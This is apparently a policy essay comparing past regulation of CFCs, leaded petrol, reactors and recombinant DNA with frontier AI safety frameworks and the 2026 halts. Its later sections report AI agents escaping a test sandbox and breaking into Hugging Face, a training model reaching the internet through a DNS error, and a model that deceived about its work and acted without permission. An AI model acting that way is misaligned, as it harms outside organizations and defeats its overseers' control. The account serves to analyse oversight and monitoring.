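A standard for each experiment, reactor or gallon leaves people free to add more of them. Recombinant DNA research, high-containment laboratories, early reactors and early leaded petrol all grew under standards of this kind. The ozone treaty instead limited each country's total, and even a modest limit on the total can severely restrict an activity that would otherwise grow. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, a study of DuPont's role in the treaty, report that CFC use seemed likely to keep growing by several per cent a year. At 3% a year, it would have reached about 1.5 times its 1986 level by 2000. The 50% cut agreed in 1987 would therefore have eliminated about two-thirds of the CFC use otherwise expected that year. Falkner (2005) considers the original treaty only a partial solution, and thinks the revisions after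 1987 turned it into a means of eliminating emissions.

A limit on the total works only if it is low enough, and the European Community's 1980 freeze on CFC capacity set it too high. A limit per unit can shrink the total if regulators cut the limit faster than the number of units grows. The American limit on lead per gallon fell so quickly after 1982 that sales of leaded petrol would have had to grow elevenfold in a little over three years to keep total lead use from falling.

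US reactors are the clearest exception. The limit applied to each reactor and nobody capped the number, yet utilities stopped ordering them. The timing of the orders suggests that the halt came mainly from causes outside the rules.

A limit per unit is least useful when a single accident could be catastrophic. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study of whether the 1975 meeting offers lessons for other risks, gives the example of an organism that escapes from a laboratory about once a month until precautions halve the chance. The precautions halve the problem if the organism causes a brief stomach ache, but if it would destroy civilization, they only delay that by about a month.

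*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) distinguishes "substantive" regulation, which governs what people may do, from "process" regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Limits on totals are mostly substantive, while standards per unit are mostly process rules. Process rules can still prepare the way for limits by producing evidence. For example, researchers could compare members of the chemical industry's safety programme with non-members only because the law made larger plants report their emissions.

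### Someone who can refuse

The power to refuse a project mattered most where nobody could override it. Somerville's aldermen turned away the Genetics Institute, and New York State kept the Shoreham reactor from operating. Massachusetts tried the same tactic at Seabrook, but the NRC overrode it. In 1969 Minnesota tried to limit a new plant's radioactive releases to about 3% of what the AEC allowed (Walker and Wellock, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, 2010). Federal courts then ruled that only the AEC could set such limits.

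People with the power to refuse may choose not to use it. Cambridge eventually allowed recombinant DNA work under an ordinance only slightly stricter than the NIH guidelines, according to Time's *Doomsday*. In 1963 the American military chiefs gave up a likely veto in return for more underground testing.

Opponents without a veto sometimes won by causing delay. Power plants in the 1960s returned their cooling water to rivers 10 to 20 degrees Fahrenheit warmer, which could harm fish. Reactors wasted more heat than coal plants. The AEC refused to regulate this heat because it believed the law gave it power only over radiation. Utilities resisted the cost of cooling towers until they found that lawsuits, postponements and lost goodwill cost them more. By 1971 most plants built or planned on inland waterways included cooling systems. Walker and Wellock think the dispute also turned many environmentalists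 from ambivalence to open opposition.

### Promises to stop

Before 2026, none of these regimes had a stop rule for the whole activity. The new American policy on pathogen research comes closest, but it applies only to individual experiments.

Ethyl and DuPont both promised to stop if someone showed that their product was harmful. Ethyl never stopped. In 1987 DuPont's representatives were still telling Congress that the science on CFCs was not conclusive, according to Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. DuPont agreed to stop only once it had both new evidence and the prospect of profitable replacements. Neither company said how much evidence would be enough, and each left the decision to itself.

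The recombinant DNA pause of 1974 worked better, although it was only a request in a letter. Grace found that everyone observed it, including scientists who disagreed with it. She reports that companies later followed the NIH guidelines more rigorously than most universities, because they had more money for safety and strong reasons to comply. Legal force does not separate enabling regimes from constraining ones, since the voluntary letter stopped some research completely, while the binding treaty of 1963 left governments free to develop new weapons underground.

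But the scientists had designed their pause to end once they agreed on precautions. Grace thinks it is unclear whether they would have extended it if the danger had looked somewhat worse, because many wanted to avoid outside regulation and return to their experiments. A minority opposed any constraint on science.

### Proof and measurement

When critics have to prove harm, an activity can grow for decades while they look for evidence. Casper and colleagues quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They argue that industries have often demanded more evidence to delay regulation. Their examples are tobacco, acid rain, ozone depletion and climate change, all of which turned out to be real hazards. Recombinant DNA did not turn out to be a real hazard, and if the scientists of 1975 had waited for proof of safety,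 they would have delayed human insulin and much else for little benefit.

Kourilsky, the French scientist at Asilomar, saw that they could not have obtained that proof without doing the research. *Trust in Science* quotes him asking how anyone could find out the truth "without experimenting". Containment allowed research to go ahead without that proof when the harm from a containment failure would be small or recoverable.

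The amount of proof required and the independence of the regulator matter more than who formally has to supply the proof. Reactor companies always had to show that their plants would be safe, but they still built many because at first they had to satisfy only a lenient agency that wanted the plants. Governments eventually restricted both lead and CFCs without waiting for conclusive proof of harm.

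Both kinds of regime commonly used proxy measures, but cigarette manufacturers could lower machine-measured tar with ventilation holes without lowering smokers' intake. Companies could not do the same with tonnes of CFC produced, because making less left less to release. Scientists also checked the air for CFCs, and *The atmosphere is not following protocol*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, recounts how this exposed the unexpected emissions of 2018.

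Direct measurement can also narrow attention. Scientists could measure fallout in milk and bones, and the 1963 treaty addressed it, but nobody could measure the danger of new weapons in the same way.

### Authors, revisions and accident bills

People who benefit from an activity tend to write rules that let it continue. In 1955 Willard Libby, an AEC commissioner, thought the "great hazard" was that unnecessary regulation would stop nuclear power before it got started. Grace reports that Berg, Watson and Singer noticed that scientists judged their own experiments safe but worried about other people's. Robert Pollack, the biologist who first objected to Berg's plan, admitted that he would probably have explained away the danger if the work had been his own.

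Even so, who wrote the rules is a poor predictor of whether they enabled or constrained growth. Scientists wrote the early DNA rules, and some of their colleagues found them too strict. DuPont supported the ozone treaty. The NRC had no duty to promote reactors, but it licensed more than forty after Three Mile Island. In *Self-Regulation of Science*, Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016) acknowledge that the CDC's 2014 accidents seem to show that scientists cannot regulate themselves, but conclude from the early NIH guidelines that they can.

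Whether rules tightened can't explain the outcome, because it is nearly the same thing. Loosening rules is also not always a failure. The NIH relaxed its rules because it had learned more about the hazard, while the advisers on lead in 1959 lacked the studies to justify relaxing theirs.

The procedure for changing the rules may have helped determine whether they enabled or constrained growth. A majority of the ozone treaty's members could speed up the cuts for everyone, an approach that IGSD's *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) calls "start and strengthen". Under the 1963 test ban treaty, any of the three original members could block an amendment. When other countries tried to turn the treaty into a full ban in 1991, the United States opposed them and the attempt failed.

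Liability had mixed effects. Lawsuits did the most to end American asbestos use, and the cap on nuclear liability removed an obstacle to building reactors. Lead and CFCs disappeared even though their makers paid for almost none of the harm. At Asilomar, fear of liability pushed scientists to agree on rules that let them keep working.

### Substitutes and profits

The substitutes for CFCs were expensive, though people often credit cheap substitutes for the success of the ozone treaty. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of the main CFCs. According to Dialogue Earth, DuPont identified the leading replacement in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. But customers had little reason to buy it while CFCs were freely available.

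DuPont expected higher profit margins on the replacements because fewer companies could make them. Buyers would hardly notice the price, since the chemical was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. Meanwhile, CFCs had become a poor business. Their real price had not risen for more than a decade, and the American aerosol ban of 1978 had left US producers with spare capacity, which helped give DuPont an interest in the later rule.

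Some writers give public alarm less credit. Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* reports that in a survey taken just after the treaty was signed, Americans ranked ozone depletion fourteenth of 28 environmental problems. But that survey cannot show what had moved companies earlier. In 1975 the consumer products company Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other companies followed, putting up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk.

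Leaded petrol followed a similar course. General Motors wanted unleaded fuel only after the law limited other exhaust pollutants. For both lead and CFCs, the substitute mattered because a rule had made it worth selling.

### Demand, government money and accidents

Demand explains the growth in reactor orders better than rules do. Nuclear plants made up 17% of the generating capacity that American utilities ordered in 1965 and 49% in 1967, though the licensing rules had hardly changed. Walker and Wellock attribute the increase to manufacturers' low prices, concern about coal smoke, and agreements between utilities to share power, which made large plants less risky.

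The halt in the American fleet's growth is harder to explain. Utilities placed their last reactor orders the year before the Three Mile Island accident, and Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate that 40% of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before it. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue that the accident stopped the fleet from growing by turning the public against nuclear power. It came too late to start the decline, but it may help to explain why orders did not recover.

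Later events suggest that a willing regulator would not have been enough. According to EIRP (2026), a think tank, Congress raised the NRC's budget by two-thirds in the 2000s and the agency hired staff for an expected wave of applications, but the nuclear revival did not come. Physics Today reported that in 2021 the government's energy statisticians still expected nuclear capacity to shrink by 2050, partly because gas was cheap and electricity demand was growing slowly. Interest has grown again since data centres began to need more electricity.

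Cost depends partly on regulation, though. In *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics*, Cooper sees the conflict between safety and cost as the central tension in the industry's history. Safer plants cost more, so some decisions that look like market decisions are responses to safety requirements.

Where governments ran or paid for the activity, their priorities mattered more than the design of the rules. Biodefence money paid for the high-containment laboratories, and the end of the Cold War did more than the 1963 treaty to stop nuclear tests.

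Visible accidents usually led to a pause and new rules, and then the activity resumed. This happened after the deaths of lead workers in 1924 and the Baneberry leak in 1970. The Antarctic ozone hole had a more lasting effect, but by then American producers had a commercial reason to accept limits.

### Growth and harm

Regimes that enabled growth did not necessarily do harm. Recombinant DNA research grew enormously, and the hazards that scientists feared in 1975 have caused little known harm. Biochemists who had never handled dangerous microbes also learned better laboratory habits from the guidelines. Grace reports a possible downside: worry about engineered germs may have distracted people from the use of natural germs as weapons.

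Leaded petrol also grew, and it poisoned people on a very large scale. Low-tar cigarettes probably did harm although smoking declined.

Constraining a technology can prevent harm or cause it. According to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, the ozone treaties helped prevent two million cases of skin cancer a year. Poberejsky and Gex estimate that the United States could have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths if reactors had displaced fossil fuels. Their figure assumes a very large reactor fleet, which utilities might never have bought, so it is better evidence of the harm from coal than of the harm from nuclear regulation.

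### What nine rows can and cannot support

The nine rows cover only seven technologies, and people remember most of them because something went badly wrong or unusually well. The table leaves out rules that worked quietly or stopped a technology before anyone had heard of it. Even if each of the eight features had only two possible values, there would be 256 combinations, so nine rows cannot separate their effects.

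The coding also depends on the source. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* states that none of the federal, state or local proposals to control the research became law. From this, a reader would conclude that no outside body had restricted the work, but the Cambridge ordinance did.

The before-and-after pairs are the most useful comparisons because the product stayed much the same. But public attitudes, prices and scientific knowledge changed along with the rules, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of the rules. Studies of many firms, such as King and Lenox's, provide stronger evidence on a narrower question.

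With those limits, the features rank as follows, from the best supported to the least:

1. A limit on the total, set below current use and enforced. CFC use and open-air tests by treaty members both fell under one. This is partly true by definition, but standards for each unit shrank an activity only when regulators cut them very quickly.
2. Somebody outside the activity who can refuse it and make the refusal hold. Shoreham supports this, while Seabrook shows how a refusal can fail.
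3. A demanding standard of proof, judged by someone who does not want the activity to grow. Lead and reactors support this, though other things changed at the same time.
4. A measure of harm that operators cannot improve without reducing the harm. Low-tar cigarettes are the main evidence.
5. A procedure that lets a majority tighten the rules. The evidence is mostly the contrast between the ozone treaty and the test ban.
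6. Making operators pay for accidents. This helped to end asbestos use, but lead and CFCs disappeared without it.
7. Rules written by outsiders. Insiders often favoured growth, but they also wrote or supported some strict rules.
8. A stop rule set in advance. No regime tried one on a whole activity, so there is almost no evidence for or against it.

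## What do frontier AI safety frameworks allow and forbid?

Several developers of frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, have published conditions under which they would stop, which earlier industries almost never did. Their frameworks let a company build ever more capable models as long as it adds particular safeguards when models reach certain thresholds. They forbid the company to continue without those safeguards, but the company itself judges whether they are good enough, and Anthropic dropped the strictest form of the rule in 2026. Models reached several thresholds in 2025 and 2026, and developers responded with real safeguards and some delays. But most of the halts in 2026 followed incidents or bad test results.

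### How a threshold works

In a frontier AI safety framework, the developer names dangerous abilities, tests its models for them, lists the safeguards that a model with those abilities needs, and commits to a response if those safeguards are not ready. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023. The policy's "AI safety levels", modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, required stronger safeguards for more dangerous models.

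OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for a model's cyberattack capabilities, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit attacks today, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, called zero-days, in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a high-level goal.

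OpenAI tests its models during development and before release. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and recommends safeguards. The company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees them.

Before OpenAI releases a High model, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it must secure the model while building it. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. But the 2025 text set out standards only for High models, and OpenAI was to "halt further development" of Critical ones until it had specified standards for them. OpenAI can end this halt by writing a standard and deciding that it has met it.

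The framework also leaves many harms out. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks an ability only if it can measure that ability, existing tools could not already cause the same harm, and the harm would be immediate or irreversible. It tracks cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI has other rules for lesser harms, but the promise to halt doesn't cover them.

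### How the promises to stop changed

Anthropic's first policy committed it to stop regardless of what its competitors did. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy, under which the safety levels "implicitly" required Anthropic "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outpaced its safety procedures.

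In October 2024 Anthropic kept the commitment but loosened the procedure around it. It stopped fixing its tests in advance, because the best tests changed faster than its board could approve them. Staff instead had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that its latest tests had been three days late and that some had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It thought these lapses posed minimal risk, and it deserves credit for publishing them. But it responded to the missed deadline by extending the interval between full assessments from three months to six, on the grounds that rushed tests were worse.

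The larger change came on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the less careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. It conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen". In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, it blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

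Anthropic now separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that could help a well-resourced group make new biological weapons, it recommends that the industry adopt security at roughly level 4 on a scale from the American research institute RAND. That level is meant to stop most operations by the strongest hacking organizations. Anthropic itself promises only to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, confirms that the company dropped its commitment to pause but did not weaken its existing safeguards.

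Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model that can dramatically speed up research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model can show that they have contained the risk. Anthropic does not have to wait if the race is close and one competitor is careless, which is the situation it was preparing for when it rewrote the policy. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

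In exchange, Anthropic must now publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models and why it thinks the benefits justify them. Outside experts must review the report if it covers a very capable model and leaves out important information. Anthropic also publishes safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", and grades its own progress. The goals do lead to some work. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards in October 2026, almost three months early. But a company gives up much less by meeting a research goal than by stopping development, so this is weak evidence of how Anthropic would behave if safety required a long delay.

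OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, rated models from low to critical after taking their safeguards into account. OpenAI would release only models rated medium or lower, and continue developing only those rated high or lower. The 2025 text replaced the ratings with the two thresholds and stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous ability. Its "marginal risk" clause lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

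Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". It originally planned to pause development or release, or take other precautions, if a model neared a threshold before the safeguards were ready. When it revised the framework in February 2025, it described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them too. By early 2026 all three companies had made at least some of their safeguards depend on what their rivals did.

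### What companies did at the thresholds

Anthropic reached the first important threshold in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its third safety level. It could no longer rule out that the model could help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons. Although it had not established that the model could do this, it added filters that block help with such weapons and tightened security for the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how a model behaves and that a thief would need to copy it.

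Here the framework worked much as Anthropic had described it, since a threshold led the company to spend money on safeguards it might otherwise have put off. But eight days before the release, Anthropic amended a footnote to the security standard. The footnote had excused the company from defending against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and the amendment extended the exemption to any sophisticated insider. Anthropic called the revision minor, though it made the standard easier to meet just before the standard took effect.

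OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, was Critical. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, it confirmed that Astra was its first model to cross the Critical threshold. Using automated tests and outside experts' assessments, it had found that Astra could break out of a well-protected web browser and run commands on the underlying computer.

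The 2025 framework was then in force, so OpenAI had to halt further development until it had specified safeguards for Critical models. On 18 August, many of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold until they could move to more secure systems, while others continued under stricter controls. On 28 August, OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. Four days later, it declared Astra Critical, described the safeguards that such a model needs, and concluded that Astra's were sufficient for release.

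OpenAI arguably fulfilled the rule's purpose, because it slowed down, strengthened its protections and only then went ahead. But it described the required safeguards once it had a model that needed them, and it announced in the same post that they were needed and that it had succeeded in putting them in place. As far as OpenAI's public statements show, Astra was never officially Critical while its safeguards were officially missing.

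The safeguards seem substantial. In OpenAI's own tests of jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's restrictions), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still failed to refuse about one in twelve. OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and at first planned to offer the most advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers. The threshold therefore restricted who could use one dangerous ability and probably slowed the model's release for a few weeks.

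Anthropic crossed a different threshold in November 2026, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. This threshold concerns AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have otherwise. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article, compares the filings Anthropic made to the American financial regulator. On 2 November the company warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. On 10 November it reported that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The last two statements can both be true because the policy covers the company's expected pace as well as any single model.

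METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had reviewed Anthropic's private data and calculated from the company's August figures that progress was already 1.97 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, just below the threshold of 2. METR thought that Anthropic might have crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned against this. The forecasts behind the November decision are harder to check, because Anthropic withheld some of them. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who argued that publishing what drives the speedup would show other developers how to go faster, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

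Earlier versions of the policy would have required Anthropic to have the required safeguards in place or stop. Version 3.0 and its revisions require it to carry out its own plans, which include logging all critical work on AI development, using AI to search the logs for security threats, starting ambitious security research, and testing whether its models have dangerous goals. Anthropic also recommends that any developer at this point be able to argue strongly that even its own chief executive could not misuse the models to cause a catastrophe, but it has not committed to this itself. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic is considering another update to the policy to keep humans in control of how it builds new models.

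### The halts of 2026

Developers halted work at least five times in the second half of 2026.

| When | What the company held back | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| July and August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and its largest planned run until 28 August | Its AI agents broke into another company, and then Astra neared the Critical level |
| August | Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks | Its models had broken into outside organizations during tests |
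| September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | A model in training reached the open internet |
| Late September | OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests |
| November | Anthropic postponed its next large training run to January | Higher safety standards that it set for itself |

Only the first halt was clearly connected to a capability threshold, and even that one began with an accident. In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills escaped their *sandbox*, a sealed-off computing environment, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the break-in and Astra's possible Critical level as reasons for slowing down. But immediately after the break-in, before it suspected that Astra was Critical, OpenAI had already stopped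 some of its models from using tools.

The incident also exposed a gap in the framework. The 2025 text required safeguards against a High model acting on its own when the company used it internally on a large scale, but the escape happened during a test. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and the largest training runs, and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. It has since required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and testing with tools on models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This monitoring increases the computing power needed for that work by roughly 20%.

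In September the new monitoring caught a model in training that had got online by exploiting a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. When OpenAI replayed the July escape, the new system raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the break-in. The September pause resulted from an incident too, though the escape also gave OpenAI reason to doubt that its safeguards met its own framework.

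OpenAI pulled GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, treated the decision as normal business, and the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks later. Companies in many industries withhold products that fail internal tests. This model's faults would have annoyed customers as well as endangered others, so OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to withhold it.

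Anthropic's delay of its next AI model is the clearest case of restraint without an accident. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, announced the delay on 30 November. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that it will last at least six weeks and that Amodei denied it was prompted by any actual or suspected incident. Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work and will try waiting 14 days before using a new leading model to help build better ones. The delay came less than three weeks after Anthropic told investors that it had met its AI research threshold, so the two may be connected, but Amodei presented these steps as voluntary.

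In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to rewrite its framework to deal with what it had learned. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. OpenAI hopes these documents will eventually be as thorough as a *safety case*, the evidence-based argument that aviation and nuclear companies make about their risks. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before public release. The older thresholds mostly covered what a model could do, while these reviews also cover how it behaves.

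### What the grades measure

An outside assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored twelve of the frameworks as written on 65 criteria taken from risk management in AI and in established industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

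The frameworks scored lowest on the criteria that determine whether anyone can hold a company to its commitments. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate, because they relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most scored near zero on looking for unidentified dangers, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Many developers wrote that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing, and it was often unclear who would make the final decision. Stelling and colleagues also found that some developers had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification.

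The scores depend heavily on the benchmark, which comes from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers at SaferAI, an organization that campaigns for better AI risk management. They acknowledge that scoring involved judgement, and that they recorded only whether a commitment existed, not how good it was or whether the company kept it. For instance, OpenAI's monitoring after July would earn no points until OpenAI wrote it into its framework. The study came out in December 2025, before Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, so Anthropic's 34% is for a policy that no longer exists.

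### What the law adds

Laws now require some developers to have a safety framework but let them decide most of its contents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers the models they use internally. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what would count as a violation. The fines therefore give companies a reason to keep their commitments, but also to make fewer of them.

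Anthropic responded with two documents. In its main policy, it says it meets legal requirements through "separate compliance frameworks". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, cites the activist Nathan Calvin's complaint that the document Anthropic wrote for California contains no binding rules on internal use. If Calvin is right, California may be unable to fine Anthropic for breaking many of the promises in its main policy.

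New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers whose general-purpose models pose what the law calls systemic risk can comply by signing a code of practice, which specifies in more detail what a framework must include and requires them to submit it to the EU's AI Office.

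None of these laws restores Anthropic's abandoned promise to stop if its safeguards were not ready. Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes legislation that would. Under this proposal, regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model whose risks they found unacceptable, and no company could cross certain thresholds without better safeguards. Amodei still thinks a general pause in AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", but such a law would also bind Anthropic's American competitors, which would address the objection that led Anthropic to weaken its own rule.

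## Do AI frameworks resemble the earlier regimes that enabled growth?

Frontier AI safety frameworks look much like the rules under which recombinant DNA research and early nuclear power grew, at least in their design. Developers write the rules, judge their own compliance, and set standards for each model without limiting the total. There is little evidence, however, that the frameworks have made AI grow.

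### The charge that frameworks are a licence

The idea of responsible scaling policies came from people who wanted to make AI safer. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) said that good policies would significantly reduce the risk, but that voluntary commitments would probably be "insufficient to adequately contain" it.

Five weeks later the British government held an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, with "responsible capability scaling" on the agenda. A new campaign group, Control AI, set out to stop governments from endorsing it. Control AI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* argues that these "ostensibly cautious policies" would leave companies free to build ever more powerful models "without limits or guardrails". By its own account, the group kept scaling policies out of the summit's communiqué and led the prime minister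 to refuse to use the term when asked. But at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind.

In *Taking control*, a paper first addressed to the Bletchley summit, Andrea Miotti (2025) of Control AI repeats the physicist Max Tegmark's remark that "responsible scaling" sounded like the work of the lobbyists who coined "clean coal". Miotti makes five objections to responsible scaling policies. They presume that a model is safe until tests show otherwise, whereas companies in other high-risk industries have to show safety in advance. Nobody enforces the policies, and a company may set them aside if it decides that a competitor is more dangerous. The safeguards for the most powerful systems do not exist yet. The policies need not specify what a company will do when it finds a danger. Finally, tests cannot catch every danger, because nobody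 has a complete list of dangers to test for.

Some of these objections have held up better than others. It was unfair to say that the policies contained no concrete commitments, because Anthropic's first policy promised a pause. Anthropic later dropped that promise, largely because of competitors, as Miotti had warned a company might. But developers have sometimes acted without proof of danger. Anthropic and OpenAI have both done so when they could no longer rule out a dangerous ability.

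In a post to people who work on AI safety, Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, and his co-author Gabe claimed that many supporters of scaling policies privately wanted all progress towards human-level AI to stop but publicly endorsed the policies, which seemed more achievable. They called this lying and accused companies of using the policies to "safety-wash scaling". They also reported that when they asked for a halt, people told them that most AI safety experts disagreed and that there was an acceptable way to continue. One reader objected that a person who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15. Another asked whether most of the people accused really believed that progress should stop.

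Another critic posted a parody in which a nuclear company adopts a "responsible nuclear policy". The company admits it does not yet know how to run its plant safely, and treats anything under 10,000 deaths as acceptable. A reader replied that regulators had been much too strict with nuclear power, so a company asking for balance sounded sensible to him. The critic took the parody down because it had confused people.

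Put together, the critics' argument runs as follows:

1. Building ever more powerful AI carries a serious risk of catastrophe, as the companies' own leaders admit.
2. Nobody knows how to control the systems that the companies intend to build.
3. A framework lets a company continue while it judges its own tests and can rewrite its own rules.
4. Frameworks reassure officials and the public, who therefore do not impose a halt or a strict limit that they would otherwise have imposed.
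5. So frameworks make a catastrophe more likely than it would be without them.

The first three premises show at most that the frameworks are inadequate, which METR's researchers said from the start, and an inadequate rule can still be better than none. Premise 4 depends on what governments would have done without the frameworks, and the earlier cases are the best available guide to that. Experiments on voluntary environmental programmes support half of Premise 4, since people who learned of a modest industry programme wanted less legislation.

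### The case for conditional pauses

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped to develop scaling policies, accepted much of the critics' case in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He wrote that developers were not ready to work with very powerful AI, and that in an ideal world the safest course would be to pause immediately. But he rejected premise 4. He expected the policies to make regulation easier, because officials could see what companies were already doing and build on it. He also thought the policies would "legitimize the idea that serious precautions can be necessary". The critics think the policies legitimize scaling, but the same document could legitimize both scaling and precautions.

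Christiano said he would have "significant reservations" about the policies if he thought they made regulation harder. He had mostly recommended them where the likely alternative was less action. He guessed that very good policies, properly carried out, might cut the risk tenfold. He conceded that people could reasonably object to calling a company "responsible" if it still caused a 1% risk of human extinction.

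Evan Hubinger, who disclosed that he worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its responsible scaling policy, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it. He said they should therefore ask companies and governments to adopt that condition as a rule. He also argued that companies would agree more readily to limits on future models than on products they were already selling.

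Under his plan, companies would promise to stop when their models reached certain abilities, and to resume only when their safeguards were good enough. While models were still weak, tests of what they could do would be enough. Governments would then turn the promises into law. By the time a model might be able to seize power, researchers would have learned to examine its inner workings well enough to check that it was not deceiving them. If they had not, the law would stop the company from going further.

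Holden Karnofsky, who later led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, offered a similar defence in *We're not ready*. He hoped that people who disagreed about the size of the risk could still agree to pause under stated conditions. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Supporters of this approach often cite Asilomar. *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies*, in Harvard International Review, draws the lesson for AI that oversight and innovation are "not necessarily incompatible". That is a fair reading of the history, but it doesn't answer the critics, who object because safety rules and rapid growth are so compatible. According to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, Luis Campos, the historian who organized the fiftieth-anniversary meeting, counts three competing accounts of the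 1975 conference. People remember it as a model of self-government, a needless disruption of research, or an elitist exercise that shut others out.

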